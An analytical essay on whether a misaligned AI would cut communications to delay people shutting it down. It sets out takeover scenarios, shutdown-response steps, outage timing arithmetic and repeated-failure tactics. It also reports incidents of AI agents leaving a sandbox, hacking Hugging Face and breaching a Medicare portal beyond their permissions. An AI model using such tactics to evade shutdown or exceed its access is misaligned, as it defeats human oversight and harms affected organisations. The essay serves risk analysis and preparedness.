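# Would a hostile AI cut communications to stop people from responding?

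## What is the argument that an AI would cut communications to stop a human response?

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more misaligned AIs gain lasting power over human affairs against people's will. Nobody has observed a takeover attempt at the scale of a country or the world, so writing on the subject consists of scenarios, arguments about incentives, and comparisons with cyberattacks and wars among people.

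Much of that writing starts from a conflict over shutdown. People who discovered an AI working against them would probably use whatever power they had to disable or correct it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that this prospect gives the AI an incentive to disempower them. This reasoning does not assume that the AI hates people. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that continued operation and freedom of action can help a system achieve a quite different goal, but they add that this does not mean every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention.

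An AI in this position could interfere with infrastructure for two reasons. The first is productive use, which means controlling infrastructure to draw money, computing power, goods or energy from it. For example, an AI could break into a cloud provider's accounts and run copies of itself on the provider's machines, which it would then have good reason to keep running. The second is communications denial, which means keeping people from exchanging messages for a time, without gaining the use of the network oneself. For example, an AI could stop phone and internet service across a country for a day so that officials could not arrange to shut down the data centres it ran in. The AI would gain only the day's delay.

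*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives this distinction some theoretical support. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. In one example close to communications denial, an AI could knock out or freeze communications or transport networks and so prevent a government or corporate board from coming together to make decisions.

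### The argument in five premises

An AI that has begun to act openly against people may be most vulnerable in the first hours or days. If most of its hardware is in a limited number of known data centres, people can still cut power to those buildings, seize them or destroy them, but they have to communicate with one another to do so. An outage that prevented this communication until the AI no longer depended on those buildings would protect the AI, even if it gained no resources from the outage.

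For that reasoning to work, five things have to be true together:

1. There is a critical window, a period after the AI's hostile action begins in which a human response could still stop it.
2. An effective response needs many parties to act together.
3. Those parties depend on communications that the AI can disrupt.
4. The disruption lasts long enough.
5. The disruption hurts people more than it hurts the AI.

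This list is a reconstruction. The published statements are fragments, and most of them supply only one or two of the five.

People have a critical window to respond only if they notice the hostile action before the AI is safe from them and have an effective way to stop it. The main reason to think they would have one is that computing hardware is concentrated. Once hostile intent was obvious to everyone, an attack on a few large server sites could greatly reduce the number of AI copies running, so an AI planning a takeover would want protected premises of its own before revealing its intent. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers might justify the safety of advanced systems, describes a related concern about timing. Developers can tighten their controls after each incident if AI systems misbehave one at a time, but if many misbehave at once, the systems are more likely to achieve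 their aims before developers have time to respond.

People might also have no chance to respond, because the time when a response could succeed might pass before anyone knew of the danger. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) raises the possibility of a decentralised system with no central off switch, and suggests that a superintelligent AI's top priority might be to hide so that nobody tries to deactivate it. Sienicki and Sienicki add that the dangerous process can outlast the machine that began it, because other people and systems may already have acted on its outputs.

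Whether a response needs many parties depends on where the AI runs and who has authority over the machines. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that switching off a model is a practical and effective safeguard when it runs on known infrastructure under one operator, and a single operator standing next to the equipment does not need a national telephone network. A response needs more parties when the AI's activity crosses companies and borders. Even an ordinary cyber emergency involves many participants. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how one American agency, CISA, has to coordinate every civilian part of the federal government's domestic cyber response and work with the private sector to defend critical infrastructure. An outage could interfere with such a response at every point. Chin and colleagues divide control into sensing,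 decision-making and intervention, and with the networks down, reports don't arrive, committees don't meet and orders don't go out.

The published fragments do not address how the argument depends on how far the AI has spread. If the AI is confined to one building, people have plenty of time and little need to coordinate. If it has spread over thousands of sites in many countries, they have to coordinate to stop it, but it may already be too late. The argument works best when the AI has spread too far for any single operator to stop it, but not so far that nobody can.

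The AI would also need the technical ability to disrupt the channels responders would use, including their fallbacks. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers, thinks an AI with highly advanced capabilities could probably hack almost any system, and points to what human hackers have already done, such as causing blackouts in Ukraine in 2016. Former US Defense Secretary Leon Panetta told Axios' *The Big One* (2026) that AI tools could help adversaries turn off the lights and perhaps disable backup systems too, to prevent a timely recovery. Panetta was talking about states attacking the electricity supply, but preventing recovery is similar to stopping a response. Backups help only if they don't share the main system's weakness. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that protective arrangements that look separate may fail together when they rely on the same communications or infrastructure.

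How long an outage would have to last depends on how much time people would have needed to respond with working communications and how much of the window was left. A one-hour outage in a month-long window would hardly matter. An outage could outlast its original cause if it hindered emergency coordination and so delayed repairs. Sienicki and Sienicki describe this feedback loop, but they also say that responses can dampen a disruption, and that anyone invoking the loop has to show whether the system at hand would amplify the disruption or dampen it.

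It is far from obvious that losing communications would hurt people more than the AI. A misaligned AI needs electricity and, if it has many copies in different places, data links between them. One reader, commenting on the 80,000 Hours article, expected an AI to lose a conventional war fought today because it needs electricity to live and people do not. The reader also noted that nearly all military equipment has some manual components, but allowed that this might change. Vermeer, writing for the research institute RAND, treats a deliberate shutdown of the internet as a possible weapon against a rogue AI. He thinks it could impede the AI's spread and coordination, but would severely disrupt essential services.

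The same outage therefore appears in one body of writing as a weapon for the AI and in another as a weapon against it. If people might cut the network to stop an AI, an AI that cut it first could be helping them. An outage would benefit the AI only if it delayed people more than it delayed the AI. For that, the AI would need its own links that survived the outage, or copies that could carry on without messages. Vermeer also doubts that a shutdown would be fully effective, because the internet is redundant and spread around the globe. That redundancy would also hinder an AI trying to cut communications.

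### Who makes the argument, and how briefly

The closest thing to a full statement of this argument is one line in an undated draft essay by awestover on how to keep an AI that has already subverted its developer from taking over the world. In one of the essay's scenarios, the AI secretly builds weapons and then tries to disrupt humanity's response with misinformation and large-scale cyberattacks. Among the things those attacks might achieve, awestover writes, "Maybe just shutting down human comms would already be strong enough." The essay doesn't specify how widespread or long the outage would have to be, or what would happen to the AI's own connections. The author also reports that an adviser thinks the essay's remarks about computer security are wrong.

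Later in the draft, awestover recommends that people have some means of communication that cyberattacks cannot easily sabotage. Awestover guesses that the military probably has this by default, says AI companies should have it too, and proposes an AI counterpart to the Moscow–Washington hotline. The closest published statement of the argument is an eleven-word conjecture, and these recommendations do not add to the case for it, though they imply that awestover takes the threat to communications seriously.

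Chin and colleagues are more definite about the mechanism, and their argument does not require the AI to have a motive. It covers any fault or intervention that stops a group from setting goals, and they think even a simple AI-induced fault in train or internet services would be enough. As an example, they report that in December 2025 an AI agent called Kiro inadvertently deleted and rebuilt a software environment at Amazon Web Services, and an outage of more than 13 hours followed. The case is some evidence that an AI agent can cause an outage, but no evidence that an AI would deliberately cause one to hold off a response.

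Sienicki and Sienicki give the fullest account of what losing communications would do to a society. They argue that resilience depends on being able to organise resources as well as having them, and that a society may keep its equipment, expertise and knowledge but lose the ability to mobilise them. They write this ability as *K*<sub>coord</sub>(*t*), which falls over time as communication, institutions and reliable information deteriorate. The symbol is shorthand, and they give no scale for measuring it. In their analysis, the loss of coordination is one stage in how a local failure becomes a global catastrophe. A disruption spreads through dependent systems, feedback makes it harder to contain, and the capacity for joint action drops below what containment requires. They treat the loss of coordination as a result of cascading failure. An AI that deliberately caused it would be a special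 case, which requires the further premises about timing and asymmetry.

Most of the well-known takeover stories deal with human resistance by means other than cutting communications. In Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025), an AI uses fabricated intelligence to start a conventional war between major powers, then releases engineered pathogens that cause society to collapse. Clymer, an AI safety researcher, calls the story his worst nightmare and says it is not a prediction. The hypothetical takeover in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) happens through pandemics, a great-power conflict, or tiny machines that kill most human leaders at once.

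80,000 Hours lists seven techniques by which an AI might gain power:

- hacking
- acquiring money
- persuading or coercing people
- gaining wider social influence
- developing new technology
- scaling up its own capabilities
- acquiring destructive capacity

The list does not include cutting communications, although "weakening human institutions" appears as an example of social influence, and an AI could presumably use hacking to cause an outage. The same article retells a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI behaves perfectly while it looks for a way to act without human interference, for instance by secretly making a biological or chemical weapon. Then one day everyone in the world dies. Cutting communications would add nothing to such a plan, because people would have no time to respond.

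The absence of communications denial from these stories is only weak evidence against it, because their authors were choosing vivid examples, not compiling a complete list. But it does suggest that the tactic suits a weaker AI, one that can take down networks but is still vulnerable to people who can organise. An AI able to kill everyone at once, or to destroy organised resistance through war and disease, could permanently prevent a response that an outage would only prevent for a while.

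### Would stopping a response be the main motive?

Even if an outage might help an AI hold off a response, that might not be its main reason for causing one. Other motives could also lead an AI to attack communications, and they would tend to produce different kinds of outages.

An AI that steals computing power needs the machines it takes over to stay switched on and, for most purposes, connected. It might shut out a rival user or a system administrator, but a general outage would cut off the copies it had just placed. An AI seeking money would also need working networks, because money mostly moves over them. A wide and lasting loss of communications would therefore be poor evidence of productive use, unless the AI caused it by mistake.

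*Safety Cases* describes a "strike" in which AI systems already built into hospitals, electric grids or the food supply privately threaten to take infrastructure down unless developers help them copy out their weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model). This fits extortion better than an attempt to stop a human response. The threat has force only while there is still something to lose, and a complete outage would prevent the AI from delivering its demand and receiving an answer. An extortionist would probably cause a limited, reversible failure, perhaps as a demonstration, and say what it wanted, while an AI trying to delay a response would have no reason to announce anything.

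Using an attack as cover for another action is harder to distinguish from communications denial. In four runs of a RAND exercise, participants playing senior US officials faced a massive cyberattack that the government was struggling to attribute. In a real crisis, such confusion could hide something else. If an outage keeps people from learning about a second operation, it is both cover and communications denial. The two conflict when the AI's plan relies on deception. One possibility in awestover's draft is that an AI might use hacking to trick people into attacking the wrong target. False reports have to reach the people they are meant to fool, so an AI that depends on misinformation, impersonation or recruiting human helpers has a strong interest in keeping the network up.

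Cutting communications would also give the AI away. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* suggests that concealment might come before everything else, and a sudden nationwide loss of service is incompatible with that. People might blame a storm, a software fault or a foreign government at first, but they would start investigating. If nobody suspected the AI beforehand, the outage could prompt the response it was meant to stop.

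The claim that a hostile AI would cut communications mainly to stop a human response is defensible only when people have already identified the AI as a threat, it has more to fear from their coordination than to gain from deceiving them, and its own operations can survive the outage. In that case, delaying the response is the most natural explanation for an attack on communications. Otherwise, an AI engaged in theft or deception would benefit from a working network, and one engaged in extortion would benefit from a network that mostly works. This is reasoning about incentives, and no observed behaviour of an AI system confirms it.

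### The view that no attack would be needed

*Takeover Not Required*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rejects the idea of an AI fighting off a human response. It argues that AI systems will not have to seize infrastructure because people will willingly give them control of it, and will by default miss any narrow window in which they could take it back. MIRI is a nonprofit that tries to persuade humanity to stop building ever more powerful AI, but the essay is part of a series in which authors speak for themselves and not for the institute.

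The argument begins with competition. In 2016 Google used an AI from its DeepMind laboratory to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40%, and everyone soon has to match gains like that. In the essay's example, two investment firms have equally good trading AIs. One firm has a team study every recommendation before acting on it, while the other follows its AI blindly, makes far more trades and earns far more money. If the same pressure operates everywhere, the most capable system in the world will already be running much of the economy by the time it becomes dangerous.

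Shutdown then fails for political reasons. The author accepts that servers and power grids can physically be taken offline, but argues that there is no authority that rival parties and rival governments would all believe, and that each new generation of AI makes disconnection more expensive. The author's example is from 1931, when the US government briefly considered cutting electric power nationwide for two minutes in memory of Thomas Edison. Critics objected to the lost production and the danger to life, and President Hoover led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights instead. On this view, a fast, large-scale response to a rogue AI under uncertain and changing circumstances is "realistically impossible".

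This is a problem for the communications argument. Both accounts allow for a period when people could respond but fail to, and in the MIRI essay they fail even though communications still work. Working networks may even make a response less likely, since opponents of a shutdown can use them to organise. If disagreement alone is enough to prevent a response, an AI does not need to prevent it by force.

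The essay's evidence does not fully support that conclusion, however. A tribute to a dead inventor is a poor guide to how people behave under attack, and the author concedes that honouring a pioneer is a weaker motive than survival. The case for paralysis also depends on the danger remaining ambiguous, so that respectable experts can always say one more step is safe. The author writes that coordinated action requires shared belief in the threat. An open attack could create that belief, and a nationwide communications blackout would be hard to explain away once people had traced it to an AI. An AI that was already running hospitals and power grids while governments argued about it would gain little from a blackout, which might convince them that it was a threat. It would have much less to lose if people already recognised it as an enemy and could still reach its machines.

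## What would people have to communicate in order to stop the AI?

An outage can delay a response only where the response depends on messages. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides the handling of an AI that has escaped human control into detection, verification, response and recovery, a sequence close to the one in American guidance on cyber incidents. The messages are easier to follow if the process is divided slightly further, into detecting that something is wrong, attributing it to an AI system, deciding what to do, ordering it, carrying it out and confirming that it worked.

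| Step | Who has to talk | The least they must tell one another |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The developer's security staff, the cloud operator, the victim of any attack | What happened, where and when |
| Attribute | The victim, the developer, the cloud operator, government investigators | What traces each has found, so that they can compare them |
| Decide | The developer's executives; ministers and foreign governments if the AI has spread | What is responsible, how far it has spread, what harm a shutdown would do |
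| Order | Whoever decided, and the companies that run the data centres, networks and power supply | Which machines to stop and when, with proof that the order is genuine |
| Carry out | Staff on site, the power company, hospitals and others who would lose service | When service will stop, and who cannot comply |
| Confirm | Everyone who received an order, the developer, the governments involved | Which machines have stopped, whether copies still run elsewhere, when it is safe to restart |

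An order to switch off a building fits in a text message, but the recipient needs some reason to believe it, particularly if the AI can fake voices and documents. Attribution requires sending more information, because investigators usually have to exchange the evidence itself.

The first message would probably have to come from the company that built the AI. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that detection relies on developers' tests before release and their monitoring afterwards, with little checking by outsiders. They want developers to write and rehearse escalation protocols and prepare quick, flexible containment measures. They also want governments to agree with developers on criteria for detecting a loss of control, and to consider requiring companies to report incidents.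 But they found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, so an engineer could report exactly what had happened and still leave everyone unsure whether it was an emergency.

### One data centre or many countries

Suppose the AI runs in one data centre, on machines that its developer rents from a cloud company. The engineer who notices the problem calls a manager, the manager calls the cloud company, and a technician disconnects the machines. The power company matters only if the cloud company can't or won't act. Stopping the AI takes a handful of people, and if the phones failed, one of them could drive to the building.

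Gruetzemacher divides containment into three classes. Class 0, the lowest, covers measures that disrupt at most a single data centre, and it includes incidents that developers can easily stop without outside help. In Class 1, authorities shut down particular computing clusters or cloud regions, disrupt networks or disable robots, and they may need other countries to act with them. Class 2 means shutting down critical infrastructure, such as power, over wide areas. The collateral damage would probably affect billions of people, so Gruetzemacher would reserve it for cases where AI is about to disempower humanity.

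The step from Class 0 to Class 1 is likely to be abrupt. Gruetzemacher doubts that responders would often need to restrict just two or three data centres, because an AI that had spread beyond one would probably be running in many places or working with other systems. Responders would then need to have many more conversations. A government can give orders to companies on its own soil, but it can only ask a foreign government to order its own companies. The foreign government will want evidence before it turns off something valuable.

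Gruetzemacher proposes a series of increasingly drastic measures against a hostile AI, each needing approval from a higher level than the last. To use the more drastic ones, responders would therefore have to reach more senior people and show them better proof. For accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for anyone to supervise, the framework relies on automatic circuit breakers that work without a phone call, like those that halt stock trading when prices plunge.

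Confirming that the AI has been stopped could take longest. A contained AI might leave dormant copies of itself on ordinary consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts them when restrictions ease. People would therefore have to keep sharing their findings well after the last order had gone out, and a single country that stopped checking could undo the work of the others.

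One of Gruetzemacher's scenarios resembles the critical window. In it, a highly capable system has just become independent of its operators, but it still depends on computers that people can identify and has not yet spread widely. If those computers belong to a few companies, people would need to make only a few calls to stop the AI, so there would be few for an outage to prevent. The communications argument fits a somewhat later moment better, once the AI has spread beyond those companies.

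Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework, reasoning that a response should work even when both work poorly. That may be true of automatic breakers, but it seems less likely for a measure that a president or prime minister has to approve. RAND's exercises suggest that officials would struggle to recognise the threat.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which rogue AI agents attack the United States. RAND held the runs over two months beginning in spring 2025, with different participants each time. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. Participants played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

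Of the 50 participants across all the runs, seven were current or former government principals, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Nine of the 12 players in the third run were junior analysts, while all 11 in the fourth had government experience. The officials came from the departments of defence, state, treasury and commerce and from the intelligence agencies.

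The scenario was set 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world otherwise much like that of 2025. In the first turn, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Similar attacks had occurred around the world, according to a fictional intelligence assessment, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set about a week later, the players learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun taking over factories. The agents had no known motive and did not communicate.

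During the first turn, players in every run argued about who was behind the attack, because the best response to one suspect ruled out the best response to another. If it was China, the players considered it an act of war that called for rapid mobilisation to forestall Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, the United States might want a broad international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, the players thought an effective response would need rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks and stop the agents spreading. Mobilising against China would make that cooperation very hard to get, so a wrong guess in the first few days could lose the United States the partner it needed most, even if communications still worked.

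Players also looked for actions that made sense whoever was to blame. They settled on three:

- strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military assets, including command, control and communications
- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised
- planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles

These actions matter for the communications argument because officials could start them before they had finished attributing the attack. But the players were not confident that the government could do even this. They did not know which systems were most at risk or how to disconnect them safely. Shutting down robots and vehicles would require help from the companies that made and ran them, some of which were abroad. Some players wanted physical off switches built into the machines in case the AI had compromised the shutdown software.

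By the second turn, every group was recommending action that would require large-scale coordination with companies, foreign partners and civil society. In one of the four runs, participants pointed out that an AI this widespread would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so officials could not rely on the usual ways of reaching people. They asked for secure and trusted communications, which in practice means an out-of-band channel, one that does not depend on the network that has failed or been compromised. Unlike a network that is down, a compromised one may still carry messages, but a minister can't be sure who sent them or who else is reading them. In their summary, Smith and colleagues attribute the wish for secure communications to "many participants", but their detailed account traces the point about telecommunications to the single run.

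The exercise is better evidence of what officials would want to know than of how long they would take to find out. RAND's designers chose the one-week gap and supplied the attribution. The players also discussed everything as one group, with an expert to brief them, so nobody had trouble reaching a colleague.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports similar problems in later exercises, where senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members responding to criminals who used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed thresholds for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they faced instead of responding. They depended on whatever the model's developer chose to tell them, and international negotiations moved too slowly for the crisis. The attackers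 were people, so the exercises test only part of the problem, but nothing in them suggests that officials would recognise an AI threat quickly just because they could talk to one another.

### Hugging Face: nine days to identify the agents

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability in what it believed was an isolated environment. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were looking for material that might help them solve their test tasks. They were not attempting a takeover, and nobody's communications had failed, so the case gives some idea of how long people can take to recognize what is happening under fairly good conditions.

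OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. In May an internal team saw an agent using a shared software server as a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to agents in a hacking evaluation. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported. Late on 4 July the agents' heavy use of the server made it fail, and an investigation then found that they had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, but the leaders in charge of incident response still did not understand what the message board meant.

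The agents were back on the internet by 8 July. Fortune (2026), using dates from Hugging Face, reported that the attack lasted from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI says the agents compromised Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, after spending two days gathering passwords and other means of access.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion that same week. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the attack from end to end. But the company did not know whose system it was, and Scientific American quoted its statement that the language model involved was "still not known". On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company knew at the time that OpenAI's own agents had carried out the attack.

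A new alarm went off at OpenAI at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. They had not yet seen any sign of a connection to Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and told the company, which had already replaced two of the same credentials after its own investigation. That investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's server. Comparing the two sets of findings established the link, and OpenAI announced it on 21 July.

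Nine days had passed since the agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems, and shutting down everything involved took about nine more. By 23 July OpenAI had reported that all work on that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July it found one more version still handling a small amount of traffic. The shutdown took this long even though a single company controlled all the machines and wanted them off.

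OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It is now writing rules on which AI behaviour staff must escalate, and on who may pause a system, isolate it or notify outsiders. Somani and colleagues had found a year earlier that these rules were missing.

### Medicare: twelve weeks to tell the government

The second case was slower. OpenAI had asked an experimental agent to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. When the agent could not get the figures in the ordinary way, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, puts the intrusion at about 4 to 5am on 19 June in eastern Australia. It was still 18 June in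 UTC, the date Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

OpenAI only discovered the intrusion in August, while reviewing old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had documented it by 12 August. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) also dated the discovery to mid-August and reported that the review had identified activity at four Australian government organisations.

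OpenAI then waited about four weeks before emailing Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at 2:42am on 10 September, Australian time. It used an address meant for security tips from the public, and staff saw the message during a daily check of the inbox almost 36 hours later. After a weekend, on 15 September, the agency confirmed the vulnerability, told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, at 5:26pm, and took the portal offline at 6pm. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September.

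TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* reported that OpenAI has since accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The agency had rated the incident as low in impact, and OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patient records. Officials would surely have moved faster if people had been dying, so the slow handling after 10 September is weak evidence of how people would respond to a real emergency. The eight weeks before OpenAI noticed anything are more worrying, because people can't respond to an incident they don't know about, however urgent it is.

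### If recognition is the slow step

These cases suggest an objection to the communications argument, because people were slow to recognise the problem even though email and telephones worked throughout. Recognition took nine days in one case and about eight weeks in the other. People at OpenAI began shutting down the evaluation within hours of taking the 19 July alarm seriously, and Services Australia took the portal offline the same day it confirmed its vulnerability. If an AI could make itself safe from people within a week, and people needed nine days to recognise the problem, the AI would win without cutting communications.

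In the Hugging Face case, an outage also led people to discover what AI agents had done. OpenAI's staff did not stop anything after the alarm of 27 June, but when a server failed a week later, they looked again and found that the agents had taken control. The failure involved one server at one company, and the agents caused it through overuse, apparently by accident.

Recognising the threat also depends on communication. Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it but not whose they were, while OpenAI knew that its agents had misbehaved but not that they had attacked Hugging Face. They worked out what had happened by exchanging messages about stolen credentials. Governments would depend on such exchanges even more. Players in the RAND exercise noted that the US government has limited means of monitoring an AI's behaviour and would need information from the owners and operators of the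 affected networks. A national outage would interrupt that flow of information. Investigators would also have to find out who caused the outage, and foreign governments would be among the main suspects. The players' dilemma over China would then get worse, because they would have less evidence to base a decision on and more difficulty reaching Beijing.

This reply is right when recognition requires several organisations to compare evidence. But most of the delay in these two cases occurred inside one organisation, and an outage would have lengthened it very little. OpenAI already had the evidence behind the June alarm and misjudged it. It had the records of the Medicare intrusion for weeks before anyone looked at them, and then kept the finding to itself for about a month.

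The timing of the outage would also matter. If OpenAI had lost its outside communications on 12 July, the loss would hardly have affected its recognition of the attack, because nobody there was looking for one, and the agents would have lost their route to Hugging Face. The same outage on 20 July would have blocked the exchange that identified the agents. An AI that cut communications to protect itself would do best to wait until people had begun to compare evidence or had just agreed on what to do, and it would have to know that they had reached that point.

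## How long would the outage have to last, and would it slow the AI too?

An outage saves the AI only if it makes people finish their response after the AI is already safe from them. Four lengths of time decide whether that happens:

- *R*, the response time people need with working communications
- *W*, the critical window for stopping the AI
- *H*, the delay the outage causes people
- *A*, the delay the outage causes the AI

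*R* and *W* both run from the moment the hostile action begins. With an outage, people finish at *R* + *H* and the window closes at *W* + *A*, so communications denial succeeds if

*R* + *H* > *W* + *A*

This is the same as *H* − *A* > *W* − *R*. The left side is the net delay, and the right side is the time people would have had to spare if their communications had worked. If *R* is longer than *W*, people would have been too late even without an outage, so an outage can turn defeat into success for the AI only when *R* is shorter than *W*.

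Suppose, for illustration, that people need five days to respond (*R*). If the window (*W*) is 14 days, the net delay has to exceed nine days. If the window is six days, the net delay has to exceed only one day. If it is four days, the AI wins without any outage. A few days' difference in *W* can change how much delay the AI needs, or whether it needs any, and neither people nor the AI would be likely to know *W* or *R* that precisely.

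The net delay also differs from the length of the outage. In the 14-day example, if an outage delays people by ten days and the AI by two, people finish on day 15 and the window closes on day 16, so the response still succeeds. *H* may be shorter than the outage, because technicians who already have their orders can keep disconnecting machines while the phones are down. It may also be longer, if ministers have to start again from outdated information when service returns.

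The net delay can even be negative. Suppose people need eight days to respond but the window closes after six. An outage that delays them by one day and the AI by four would let them finish on day nine, before the window closes on day ten. This is the reasoning behind proposals that people should cut the network themselves.

### How long is the critical window?

Published accounts of AI takeover rarely specify how long the critical window would last. They differ on what would end it, and it could last anywhere from hours to years.

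The outage would be shortest if it only had to last until the AI had copied itself to more machines than people could find. With fast connections and somewhere to put the copies, that might take hours or days. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that agents inside leading AI companies could plausibly have started small deployments without permission but could not have made them highly robust. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

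Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI on his blog Cold Takes, argues that AIs would need an "AI headquarters", meaning property they control where they can safely run servers and factories, do research and build military equipment. Setting this up would usually take longer. The AIs might recruit people to rent or buy the property for them, or secretly use a company's own servers while faking the work the company expected. People would have until the headquarters had enough weapons or human allies that governments hesitated to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. Renting servers takes very little time, but arming a site well enough to deter an army would presumably take months.

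Most of this happens before anyone knows there is a conflict. The property officially belongs to people, and even when the AIs are visibly gathering resources, people may not realize how large the threat is. By the time the AIs attack openly, the window may have shrunk to almost nothing. An AI free to choose when to attack would wait until *W* was shorter than *R*, and then it would not need an outage. Cutting communications makes more sense for an AI that people discover early, or for one that can't wait, perhaps because its developer is about to replace it.

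At the longest, the outage would have to last until the AI could survive without people. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, published a post arguing that an AI that killed everyone today would probably doom itself, because people run the power plants and make the spare parts. The processors that AI systems run on last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Each step depends on a few key companies, and much of the knowledge is in their engineers' heads. An AI could try to learn all this work beforehand, but it would have to practise to be sure of succeeding, and people would notice an AI running its own chip factory more easily than one lying about its goals.

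One reader objected that the post exaggerates these difficulties because it never tries to solve them from the AI's side. The reader agreed that an AI would need the world to stay habitable for people for some time, and thought the interesting question was how long. The post's argument also depends on the AI having long-term goals and therefore caring whether it survives. The argument about communications does too, because an AI indifferent to its own survival has little reason to delay a shutdown.

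In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every person suddenly died. It would have to maintain its power supply and buildings, mine quartz, manufacture chips and build new power plants. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, disagree about when such a population will exist. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance of it happening within 20 years below 10%.

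Those forecasts are for a date, not for the length of the critical window, but they suggest how much work would remain for an AI that turned hostile early. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype of a humanoid robot to the hundred million or more in use worldwide that could replace human labour. He also thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that AIs may already have been trained on that work, or may learn it quickly by trial and error. She also thinks a superintelligent AI might skip robots and develop tiny, partly biological machines that reproduce themselves. In that case, the long end of the range could be much shorter.

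People could lose the ability to stop an AI before it becomes self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it plausible that AIs could take over and keep firm control while still depending on people for important physical tasks. If the AIs could force people to do that work, people would have lost the ability to stop them years before the last human job disappeared. If workers could still refuse, people would keep at least some of that ability.

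An outage can't last long enough to stop people who have years to respond. If they need a month and have five years, the AI has to impose a net delay of almost five years. An outage that long would also damage the industries the AI relies on, because companies on different continents can't make chips together without exchanging messages. Cotra and Lee discuss a weaker form of independence, in which an AI directs unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks such a society would need tens of millions of people, and the AI would lose touch with them whenever the network failed. Cutting communications is therefore a tactic for when people have only hours, days or perhaps a few weeks to respond.

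### Keeping a service down

An AI that could not cause one long outage might cause several short ones. Engineers use a simple formula for the share of time that a service works when it repeatedly fails and they repeatedly repair it:

availability = *u* / (*u* + *r*)

Here *u* is the mean time the service runs between failures, and *r* is the mean repair time. A service that runs for eight days and then takes two days to repair has an availability of 80%. To hold availability under 10%, an attacker has to keep *u* below a ninth of *r*.

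| Repair time | To stay under 10% availability, the service must fail again within |
|---|---|
| 6 hours | 40 minutes |
| 1 day | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 2 days | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| 1 week | 18 hours 40 minutes |

With two-day repairs, the AI would have to cause five failures in the first nine days. It might have to find a new method each time, because engineers who have just restored a service will look for the flaw that brought it down. If they fix it, *u* rises. If they run out of spare parts or replacement staff, *r* rises, and the AI can keep the service down with fewer attacks. The formula uses averages and does not predict which will happen.

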